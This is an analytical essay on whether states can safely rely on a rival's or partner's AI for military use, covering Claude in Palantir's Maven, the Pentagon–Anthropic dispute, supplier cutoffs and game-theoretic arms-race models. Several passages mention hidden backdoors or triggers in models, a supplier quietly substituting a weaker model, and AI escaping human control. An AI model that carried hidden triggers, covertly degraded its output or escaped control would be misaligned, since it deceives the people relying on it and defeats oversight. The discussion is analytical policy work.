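In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and helping with operational decisions. They had built it on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. According to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters story, two of their three institutions belong to the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The researchers further trained a year-old version of Llama, with 13 billion weights, on 100,000 military dialogues. Meta's terms forbade military use, but as The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* points out, the company could do little to enforce them.

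ChatBIT shows that a rival's military researchers can adapt a published model cheaply and without permission. At one byte per weight, a model of ChatBIT's size fits on a single gaming graphics card. ChatBIT is a much weaker sign of military strength, because the researchers didn't specify exactly what the tool was for, there is no public evidence that any unit used it, and far better models had been on sale for over a year. Fortune (2024) noted that within days of the Reuters story, Meta was allowing American military contractors to do much the same thing with Llama.

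The PLA later had good domestic models to choose from. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek. Tenders show what a buyer wants, not whether it works. Because DeepSeek is Chinese, these tenders aren't evidence of reliance on a rival, and if anything they suggest that the PLA prefers a domestic model when a capable one exists. The PLA may still benefit indirectly from American AI if DeepSeek copied as much from American models as its accusers believe.

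### Claude in the war with Iran

When the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, its forces chose targets with the help of Maven Smart System, a program from the American company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven's image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite and drone video. An officer checks the label, compares the aircraft or missiles that could reach the target, orders the strike and watches the result in one program. Officers previously had to move the information by hand between eight or nine systems. Anthropic's Claude was the language model inside Maven. Such a model lets analysts question the data in ordinary English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections.

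With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before the system existed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* counts more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

How much Claude contributed is unclear. An anonymous American official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. But Claude can explain little of that gain, because Palantir didn't announce that it was bringing Claude to classified networks until November 2024. The details of Claude's use in Iran are not public, according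 to the Soufan Center (2026). RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the scale and pace as new, but not AI-assisted targeting itself, which several armies already use.

The number of targets also measures speed, not accuracy. The White House claimed that every target was legitimate, but news organisations reported the destruction of civilian buildings, and critics blamed overreliance on AI. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have about 14 minutes per target to check 1,000 targets in a day. The actual staffing in Iran isn't public.

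The model may be the easiest part of a military AI system for a state to obtain from another. The American command for the Middle East fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024, and it had the bombers and missiles to act on the results. A middle power that rented Claude would get a capable assistant for its analysts, but it would still need its own satellites, drones and weapons. NATO allies that use Maven alongside American forces can benefit from more of the system, at least in wars that the United States supports.

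### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government was trying to get rid of Claude while American forces were using it in Iran. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains how this happened. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses".

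Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI could do. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to replace them.

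US Central Command used Claude to strike Tehran hours later, according to the Soufan Center. It could do so because Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract. Once a model was running on classified systems, Anthropic couldn't see the military's requests or alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic therefore refused its government permission for two uses but never cut off its access to Claude. A foreign army that rents Claude over the internet isn't protected from monitoring, changes or a shutdown in this way.

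Replacing Claude still took the Pentagon longer than planned, because so many systems contained it. The Pentagon had meant to finish by the end of August, but on 11 September Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported a later date for classified work. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (in Korean), relays a BBC report of 5 October that the department had stopped using Claude. Emil Michael, the official in charge of the department's AI, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". But OpenAI and Google had agreed to supply its classified networks, so the United States could replace one domestic company with others. A state relying on a rival's AI would have to find another foreign supplier, possibly under the same government.

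The legal fight continues because the Pentagon used two different laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 27 August the California court ruled that the label under one law was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still listed as ongoing in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, given its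 record of reversing rulings that favoured the executive. For now the Pentagon can keep excluding the company.

### Losing the tool in wartime

Companies have already denied foreign militaries the use of their services. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, recalls that in 2022 Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to attack Russian warships in Crimea, because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service there. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft may have been right, but Israel lost access because of a company's terms of service, even though it was at war and was one of America's closest partners.

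Governments have also withdrawn tools. The order against Fable 5 in June 2026 interrupted mostly civilian work, and the closest wartime cases involve satellite images. In March 2025, while pressing Kyiv to negotiate, the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, along with Ukraine's access to commercial images through an American government service. During the Iran war, the imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of the region at the White House's request. Foreign armies could find it even harder to keep access to language models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that once a military depends on frontier models, its government will demand guaranteed access and the right to override the company. This would leave companies less free to serve other states' armies as their models become more important in war.

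Gupta also fears that the supplier might slow the service or substitute a weaker model and deny it. She suggests that a delay of 200 milliseconds could ruin a strike. That might be true of software that guides a weapon, but it is unlikely to be true of a language model that already takes several seconds to answer. Weaker answers would be the greater danger, because the user might not notice them. If two of a supplier's customers went to war with each other, the supplier would affect the outcome whether it served both, one or neither.

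Downloading a model's weights solves most of these problems, but an enemy can still bomb the computers that run it. During the Iran war, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Gupta describes these as the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. In March Iran also declared 18 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, legitimate military targets. Hosting a model at home puts the computers under local law, but in the Gulf it also put them within range of Iranian drones.

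A small installation is easier to protect than a commercial data centre. The 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would fit in eight ordinary servers and draw roughly 80 kilowatts, which a diesel generator in a bunker could supply. An army could keep copies of the weights in several places at almost no cost. But it couldn't make replacement chips itself, and might need an American licence to get them during a war.

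Finally, an army may be unable to tell whether it can trust the model. The Pentagon argued that Claude was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that a judge used the same phrase at a hearing in May. Yet the Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, and it tested every Claude model before using it. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's black box. Although this weakens the case against Anthropic, it strengthens the case against relying on foreign models, because if these checks can't rule out hidden behaviour in an American company's model, a foreign buyer with less access can't either.

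Armies have long bought weapons they couldn't fully inspect. Gupta cites India's French-built Rafale fighters. France withheld the source code for their radar and mission computer, so India needs French authorisation to fit its own weapons. India knows about that restriction and can plan around it, whereas an army wouldn't know about a hidden trigger in a model until someone activated it.

### A nuclear umbrella for AI

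An ally could avoid many of these problems if its protector operated the AI on its behalf. The United States already protects Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies in this way, promising to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Most of these states have no nuclear weapons of their own.

The nuclear analogy holds in that a state can benefit from a capability without possessing it. Japan has no nuclear arsenal, but for decades it has been protected by US weapons that remain under US control. Similarly, US Cyber Command sends teams to partner countries, at their invitation, to hunt for intruders in government networks, as it did in Albania after Iranian hackers attacked in 2022. Such teams could do much more with a frontier model, and the host country would not need an account with the model's supplier.

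A promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons deters attack even when people doubt it, because retaliation would be so destructive. Suppose an attacker expects to gain *G* from attacking the ally, would lose *L* if the protector retaliated, and thinks the chance of retaliation is *p*. If it weighs only the average outcome, it will hold back when *p* is greater than *G*/*L*. If the loss would be 20 times the gain, any chance above 5 per cent is enough. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, used the same figure when he joked that 5 per cent credibility would deter the Russians but reassuring the Europeans took 95 per cent.

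Retaliation with AI would usually be much milder than nuclear retaliation. If an AI-assisted cyber attack would harm the aggressor only 1.25 times as much as its aggression benefited it, the protector would have to seem at least 80 per cent likely to launch the attack to deter the aggressor. The protector would also find it hard to advertise the threat, because everyone knows roughly what a nuclear warhead does, but demonstrating a new way into an enemy's network shows the enemy what to repair.

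Most of AI's military value comes from daily work, such as reading images, planning supplies and repairing software. A nuclear weapon can protect an ally without being launched, but an analyst in Seoul who needs 10,000 images sorted by morning needs a working model. The protecting state could sort the images itself, but it would see everything the ally sent and would probably put its own forces first in a crisis.

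Britain's nuclear deterrent falls between reliance on American protection and full independence. Britain draws its Trident missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy, but builds its own submarines and warheads, and its prime minister can order a launch without American permission. If the United States ended its support, the missiles would still work for some time. The closest equivalent in AI would be an ally that held a frontier model's weights on its own military computers. The United States would probably be more reluctant to allow this, because a thief could copy the weights, which is not possible with a missile. The ally would also need new models every few months, whereas missiles last for decades.

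A security umbrella does not protect a state from the country that provides it, especially if that country's lead became a decisive strategic advantage. An ally may accept this risk because it already trusts the United States with its survival, but a non-aligned state has no promise of protection to rely on. China would be the target of the American capability, so it would have to match it, find a defence against it or persuade Washington to limit its use.

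## What arms-race models imply for a state that relies on its rival

Unlike an ally, a rival of the United States cannot rely on American AI for protection, so it has to ask what would happen if it never built anything comparable. Many strategists argue that it has to race, because whoever builds the most powerful AI first will be able to dictate terms to everyone else. In their view, coming second is intolerable even if the race itself is dangerous. Vladimir Putin made a similar claim in 2017, when he said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

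Advocates of racing assume, often without stating it, that the loser gets very little or ends up under the winner's control. If the loser could rent, download or copy the winner's AI a few months later and use it without fear, it would lose much less by coming second. People who say that a state can safely rely on its rival reject this assumption, so the two sides mostly disagree about what the loser gets.

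### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets its holder dominate all other states. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out two conditions necessary for AI to provide a decisive military advantage.

A lead in AI would put other states at the leader's mercy only if AI improved extremely fast or in a sudden leap. If it improved gradually, other states could keep up with projects of their own, or could see the danger coming and interfere. The new AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its attacker's cities isn't at the attacker's mercy.

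Some prominent people in the industry have expected such an advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would give its owners complete dominance over everyone else. The same year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

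They expect such a leap because AI research is mental work, so a good enough model could help to build a better one, which could build a better one still. If this made progress ten times as fast, a short lead would matter much more. In the earlier example, where the value of the best AI doubled every year, a follower four months behind had 79 per cent of the leader's level. With progress ten times as fast, the same follower would have 10 per cent.

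Others doubt that a lead would be decisive. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe have compared AI with electricity, whose military benefits came slowly and spread across many countries. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of a race to advanced AI could dominate the losers. Katzke and Futerman themselves accept that if progress is gradual, a state can stay competitive without leading.

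So far the public evidence looks more like gradual progress than a sudden leap. For instance, the gap in hacking skills between open and closed models shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. But this evidence covers only released models, and a leap would show up first inside a laboratory.

### What the models assume about the loser

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses how careful to be on a scale from 0 to 1. Being careful slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI is safe. An unsafe AI causes a disaster for everyone.

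A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A state that expected to benefit from its rival's AI would have a low *e*.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each chooses a level of care equal to μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller. Here *n* is the number of teams and μ is the highest possible skill. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams and μ = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

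| What each team knows | *e* = 1 (a rival's win is worth nothing) | *e* = 0.5 (a rival's win is worth half) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 42% |

Giving the loser half the prize reduces the danger in every row, while adding teams usually increases it. When nobody knows anyone's skill and enmity is at its highest, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams, 67 per cent with three and 80 per cent with five. A middle power therefore usually makes the race safer for everyone by relying on other countries' AI instead of entering it.

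*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, presents a simpler model of the choice facing two countries. It assumes that one of them is certain to develop AI that can replace people in most economic and military work. The first country to do so receives *A*, and the other receives *B* by adopting the winner's technology. Each country can develop AI at a normal pace or accelerate by giving less attention to safety. If either accelerates, both lose *K* because of the extra danger.

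When only one country accelerates, the careful one still wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *K*.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 10, *x* is 0.3 and *K* is 1. If the loser gets 2, the left side is 1.6 and both accelerate. If the loser gets 6, the left side falls to 0.8 and mutual restraint becomes stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because neither country wants to be the only one holding back. The two countries therefore still need some way to trust each other.

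Restraint is also easier in a version of the model where the countries choose repeatedly, provided the final breakthrough is unlikely in any one round and careful development brings good returns in the meantime. A country that benefits more from ordinary AI has more to lose by breaking the mutual restraint.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, ask when two states would both pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. The loser of a safe race receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. They allow a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat, and assume that a winner who raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing one. Under their formulas, if two states are equally capable and there is fairly little uncertainty about the technology, a joint pause is stable once each state thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe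 victory is good. That threshold assumes the loser gets nothing, and it falls to 0.8 if the loser keeps 30 per cent. Pausing alone while the other side races makes sense only at much higher thresholds, about 8.9 if the loser gets nothing and 5.9 if it keeps 30 per cent.

All three models therefore support the hopeful view that spillovers, the benefits that reach a losing state, make racing less attractive. But the loser in these models is always a state that tried to win, so none of them includes a state that decides from the start to rely on others. The models also don't separate the benefit a loser receives from the risk that the winner will take it away.

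### Laggards and hidden capabilities

A state that relies on its rival will usually be behind technically, and some laggards are more dangerous than others. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that gradually learn how to build a risky technology. In each period, a state can either use the version it has or wait and learn more. A more powerful version improves its chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a shared disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 after a disaster. These are Armstrong's payoffs with one subtracted from each.

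A laggard that is far behind gives up, and one that could live with its rival's victory waits until it has caught up before using the technology. The dangerous laggard is bitterly hostile to its rival and close enough to have a chance of winning. It will use a technology it barely understands because that is its best hope. A neck-and-neck race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might.

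Cutting a rival off from AI can therefore have opposite effects. It weakens the rival, which may persuade it to give up, but it also leaves the rival with less to hope for if it loses, which may push it to gamble. China's best models are only months behind the American ones, so China seems more likely to gamble than to give up. Stafford and colleagues add that third countries could in principle make such a race safer by helping either side, but that reducing the hostility between the rivals may be better.

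They also find that safer technology can increase the overall danger. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both states always use their most powerful version if each use carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. If the risk is a little higher, the laggard holds back, and above about 20 per cent the leader does too. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore lead both states to start using their most powerful version.

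Using a rival's AI also affects the race by showing a state how good that AI is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, study whether such knowledge helps. They keep Armstrong's payoffs but let luck affect the result, to a degree set by *m*, which they call decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1 in score, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if *m* is 6 and 88 per cent if *m* is 20.

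If states know each other's abilities, the race is safer when luck matters a lot, because those that are far behind stop competing. But this knowledge makes the race more dangerous when a state with even a small lead is likely to win, because states that find they are close cut corners on safety. In a simulation with strong enmity, this effect reverses at an *m* of about 6.

Both effects have happened before. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 of them and had learned that the Soviets had 4. But after the launch of Sputnik showed how far the Soviet space programme had come, the United States sped up a satellite project it had let fall behind schedule.

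A government that rents or downloads its rival's models can test them and avoid a mistake like the one about Soviet missiles. But it can test only the models it can get, and China cannot get the strongest American ones.

### An illustrative choice between building and relying

A simple calculation can include the option that the race models leave out. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and the letters are unrelated to those in the models above.

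Let full use of the best AI be worth 1 to a state. If the state relies on a rival or partner, it receives a share *s* of this benefit. But there is a chance *d* that the supplier will cut it off or use its dependence to coerce it, in which case it gets no benefit and loses *L*. On average, relying is worth

*R* = (1 − *d*)*s* − *dL*.

Building costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*. If it fails, the state goes back to relying. Building also adds *r* to the chance of a shared disaster, in which the state would lose *H*. On average, it is worth *q* + (1 − *q*)*R* − *c* − *rH*. Relying is at least as good as building when

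*q*(1 − *R*) ≤ *c* + *rH*.

The left side is the state's expected gain from building, and the right side is its expected loss, including from the added danger. The table uses *L* = 1, *c* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.8, which is about the level of the follower four months behind in the earlier example.

| | Allied middle power | Non-aligned middle power | Great-power rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of denial or coercion, *d* | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
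| Chance that building succeeds, *q* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Value of relying, *R* | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Expected gain from building, *q*(1 − *R*) | 0.058 | 0.094 | 0.736 |
| Smallest *rH* at which relying is as good | 0 | 0 | 0.636 |

The allied middle power should rely on others even if building would add no danger. It should switch to building only if the chance of denial rose above about 17 per cent. The non-aligned state is already close to that point.

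The rival should build unless *rH* is at least 0.636. If a disaster would harm it ten times as much as full use of AI would benefit it, relying is the better choice only when building raises the chance of disaster by at least 6.4 percentage points.

The rival would still have a reason to build even if its supplier could guarantee access, so that *d* was 0. It is very likely to succeed, and success would give it the missing fifth of the benefit, so it would gain 0.16 by building, at a cost of 0.1. But the guarantee would lower the *rH* at which relying is as good as building from 0.636 to 0.06, so a much smaller fear of disaster could persuade the rival not to build.

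In RAND's model, the risk of denial increases the reward for accelerating. Let *A* be 1 and *x* be 0.3 again. If the loser could count on a benefit of 0.8, the reward would be 0.04. If it discounts this benefit to 0.08 because the winner may withhold it or use it for coercion, the reward is 0.184, more than four times as much, even though the loser's AI is the same in both cases.

This calculation leaves out the risk of domination by a producer with a decisive strategic advantage, because a state that refused all foreign AI would face that risk too. If building lowers the chance of domination by *k*, and the loss from domination is *M*, then *kM* is added to the left side of the inequality. For a great-power rival that could cut the chance by 20 percentage points, with *M* at 5, this adds 1.0, which is more than everything else it expects to gain.

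For most middle powers *k* is close to zero, because a late or mediocre model would hardly worry a country that could dominate the world. But the allied middle power's margin in the table is only 0.042, so even a *k* of one percentage point, which adds 0.05, would be enough to favour building. Two governments that agree about costs and suppliers may therefore choose differently if only one believes in decisive advantage.

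### What building and copying do to access

So far we have assumed that *d* is the same whether or not the state tries to build. In practice, a supplier may resent a customer that tries to compete with it. If a failed attempt left the allied middle power with a *d* of 0.2, its relationship with the supplier would then be worth 0.44. Trying to build would be worth only 0.45 on average, compared with 0.71 for relying.

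The attempt could also have the opposite effect, because a supplier has less reason to threaten a customer that could manage without it. If even a failed project left behind enough engineers, chips and working models to reduce *d* to zero, building would be worth 0.74, slightly more than relying. That would be a stronger reason to keep some domestic ability than to try to reach the frontier, since the benefit comes from being harder to coerce.

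A state that relies on others this year can still start building later, but its chance of success may fall if its best researchers have moved abroad in the meantime.

Spillovers make racing less attractive while they last, but they also give the leader a reason to stop them. In the models of Armstrong, RAND and Roussel, the winner's prize stays the same however much the loser gets. But a company that spends billions on a model earns less if a rival copies it within months and sells the copy cheaply. American firms' defences against copying are meant to prevent that.

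Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, includes this conflict by taking the follower's share out of the leader's prize. Two states watch the potential value of advanced AI rise and decide when to deploy it. Deploying costs *I* and works safely with probability π, and the follower receives a share *S* of the value. Each state wants to go first once that value reaches

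*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

With *I* = 1 and π = 0.8, the rush begins when the prize is worth 1.25 if the follower gets nothing, 2.5 if it gets a quarter, and 6.25 if it gets 40 per cent. If the two would share the prize equally, neither has any reason to go first. Tan sets *S* close to zero for the real race because he expects self-improving AI to give the first state command of every field. If he is wrong, much of the pressure to go first disappears from his model.

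Tan proposes a treaty that would give the second state a share of the winner's gains. The treaty would help only if the second state believed the winner would share those gains, and it would be very hard to force a winner with a decisive advantage to comply.

### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that believing in decisive advantage is a reason not to race. If the United States were about to gain control over everyone else, China and Russia would have good reason to attack its data centres first, perhaps with a limited strike or a cyber attack that they hoped would not start a nuclear war. The United States could hardly keep such a large project secret. Spies might also steal the weights, in which case the American project would speed up the Chinese one.

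A state that got through this stage would still have to control what it had built. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve very quickly, and that is when researchers would have the least time to develop methods of control. By assumption, the system would also be able to defeat the world's strongest armies, so losing control of it could be fatal.

Even a superintelligence under human control would endanger the country that owned it, because the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman point out that a race to protect American democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States.

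One arms-race paper concludes that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In its numerical example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least one in nine. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give a state enough confidence to hold back.

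That low threshold depends on assuming that racing alone is worth only 2. Someone who thinks a lone winner would dominate the world safely would value it much higher, and if that value exceeds 10, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues similarly find that two states both race when they are almost level and don't fear catastrophe enough.

Tan replies more directly that a disaster caused by the rival's AI would hurt the state that waited just as much as the state that raced, so waiting offers no protection. The harm from a disaster appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, however large it is. In the build-or-rely inequality, *r* is the danger that a state *adds* by building. If its rival would release equally dangerous AI anyway, *r* is zero and so is *rH*. A state that considers itself more careful than its rival may even think *r* is negative,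 which gives it another reason to hurry.

Katzke and Futerman give an example that works the same way. Suppose the United States thinks that a superintelligence it builds has a 10 per cent chance of getting out of control, and that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will. It regards a Chinese superintelligence as equally bad whether or not China controls it. A US government that cares only about national survival will build its own.

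The two sides disagree mainly about whether the rival can still be stopped. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that someone will deploy, and he contrasts this with the RAND model, in which the countries can still choose restraint at the start. If an agreement could stop both projects, holding back would reduce the danger and *r* would no longer be zero. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, though they concede that smaller or more scattered projects would be harder to detect.

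Their argument gives a rival little reason to think it can safely stop building unilaterally. If a decisive advantage is possible, a China that relied on American AI would leave the country it fears most to pursue that advantage unopposed. To remove that fear, both countries would have to forgo superintelligence, and China could then use American models below that level or run its own. If a decisive advantage isn't possible, China could fall behind without that danger, but it would still face the ordinary risk of denial shown in the table.

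A joint agreement would also have to account for progress that laboratories keep secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that agree to slow down but see each other's progress only when a product is released. The longer a firm can keep a new model in-house, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. A state that knows its rival's AI only from the versions on sale would be among the last to learn that the agreement had been broken.

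## Whether a leading state can credibly promise to share access

A rival would have much less reason to build its own frontier AI if it could count on using the leader's, as the build-or-rely calculation showed. But a leader that promised access would have to keep its promise after it had pulled ahead, when it might no longer need the rival's cooperation. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In 1995 James Fearon used it to explain why a state that expects to grow weaker may start a destructive war now, because its rival cannot commit to not exploiting its own future strength.

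Suppose a follower first decides whether to stop its frontier programme in return for a promised 40 per cent of the gains from the leader's AI. Once the leader is safely ahead, it decides whether to hand over that share.

| What happens | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| The follower keeps building | 5 | 2 |
| The follower stops and the leader shares | 6 | 4 |
| The follower stops and the leader keeps everything | 10 | 0 |

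At the second step, the leader gains 4 by breaking its promise. The follower expects this, so it keeps building. The leader then gets 5 and the follower 2, although both would prefer the 6 and 4 they would get if the follower stopped and the leader shared. The follower should stop only if it thinks the leader is at least 50 per cent likely to share, or if a penalty for refusing would reduce the leader's payoff by more than 4.

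That penalty has to grow with the value of AI. If AI turned out to be ten times as valuable, the leader would give up 40 by sharing, and a penalty of 4 would hardly matter.

Sharing in instalments helps for a while. Suppose the same gains arrive over ten years, so that the leader gets 0.6 a year while the deal lasts and 0.5 a year if it collapses and the follower starts building again. By withholding one year's share, the leader gains 0.4 that year but loses 0.1 in every later year. It therefore has reason to keep sharing if it expects the deal to last more than four further years, but not if it expects to be invulnerable in two.

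*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen 2024) lists many ways to make American promises more believable, but warns that all of them may stop working as AI becomes very advanced. The leader might then be able to break almost any agreement with few consequences. Other states might refuse a deal just because they believed this, even if it was false.

If the lead were large but not decisive, the follower would keep some leverage. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. A leader still vulnerable to trade embargoes, sabotage or a nuclear attack would have reasons to keep its promise to share access.

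### What people have proposed to share

The best-known proposal is the "entente" in Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips and block its adversaries' supply. It would use military superiority to pressure other countries, while offering AI's benefits to more and more of them in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually, its adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain.

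*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely, defend one another against hostile AI, and align their safety rules and drug approvals. Countries with different political systems could join if they met the coalition's standards. But the paper doesn't propose a guaranteed right to use the best models, which a state would need before it could safely give up its own.

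The threat of military superiority also makes the offer of shared access less believable. Amodei thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, a country that gave up its AI programme in exchange for access would have no way to enforce the deal afterwards. China would find this much harder to accept than an American ally would.

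The physicist Max Tegmark objects in *The Hopium Wars* that the strategy virtually guarantees that China will race in response. He expects both sides to lose that race, because developers are closer to building human-level AI than to controlling it. He proposes that each country, out of self-interest, ban AI it can't control and develop only "tool AI" that people can direct. Under his plan, each country would build its own tools, so neither would have to rely on the other's promise to share, but each would still want to know that the other was obeying its ban.

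Research on benefit sharing starts from the broader question of how to spread AI's gains to countries that might otherwise miss them. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguish three things a leading state could share: inputs, such as chips, data and training for researchers; access to finished models; and a portion of the proceeds. Money is the most flexible, and a state that has received it doesn't need the giver's permission to spend it.

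They think sharing could make states less likely to race, but they doubt that recipients would believe promises to share. The United Nations has long had a target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023. Like Stafford and colleagues, they warn that helping a state that is behind could encourage it to race. Justen adds that a state might speed up its AI programme to be offered more for stopping.

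The Windfall Clause, a proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, is meant to solve the commitment problem by having AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous future profits while those profits are still hypothetical. OpenAI began with a similar structure, which capped investors' returns and left the rest to its non-profit parent, but the promise didn't last. When the company became valuable, the cap made it harder to raise money, and OpenAI dropped it in a restructuring in October 2025. The non-profit kept a stake of about a quarter.

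Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, such as monitored use of an American model, from power-sharing, such as giving China the model's weights or a veto over its use. Benefit-sharing leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, while power-sharing changes it. He suspects that the United States would have to share power to persuade China to stop developing very advanced AI, because China could otherwise give up its programme and end up with nothing.

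The most specific offer for China is much smaller. Shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, China Books Review proposed the controlled tests, described above, of Chinese companies' software with Mythos. In return, the United States would ask for restraint and make further cooperation depend on measurable changes in China's hacking. The owner of any model that passed an agreed level of ability, including China if it took the lead, would have to hold back while others repaired their defences.

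This arrangement resembles the instalments above. Washington could stop the tests if Chinese hacking continued, and China would then lose little because it would have kept its own laboratories. For the same reason, the offer wouldn't replace a Chinese frontier programme. According to the essay itself, credible talks on controlling such AI probably won't begin until Beijing has comparable models, which gives China a reason to keep building them.

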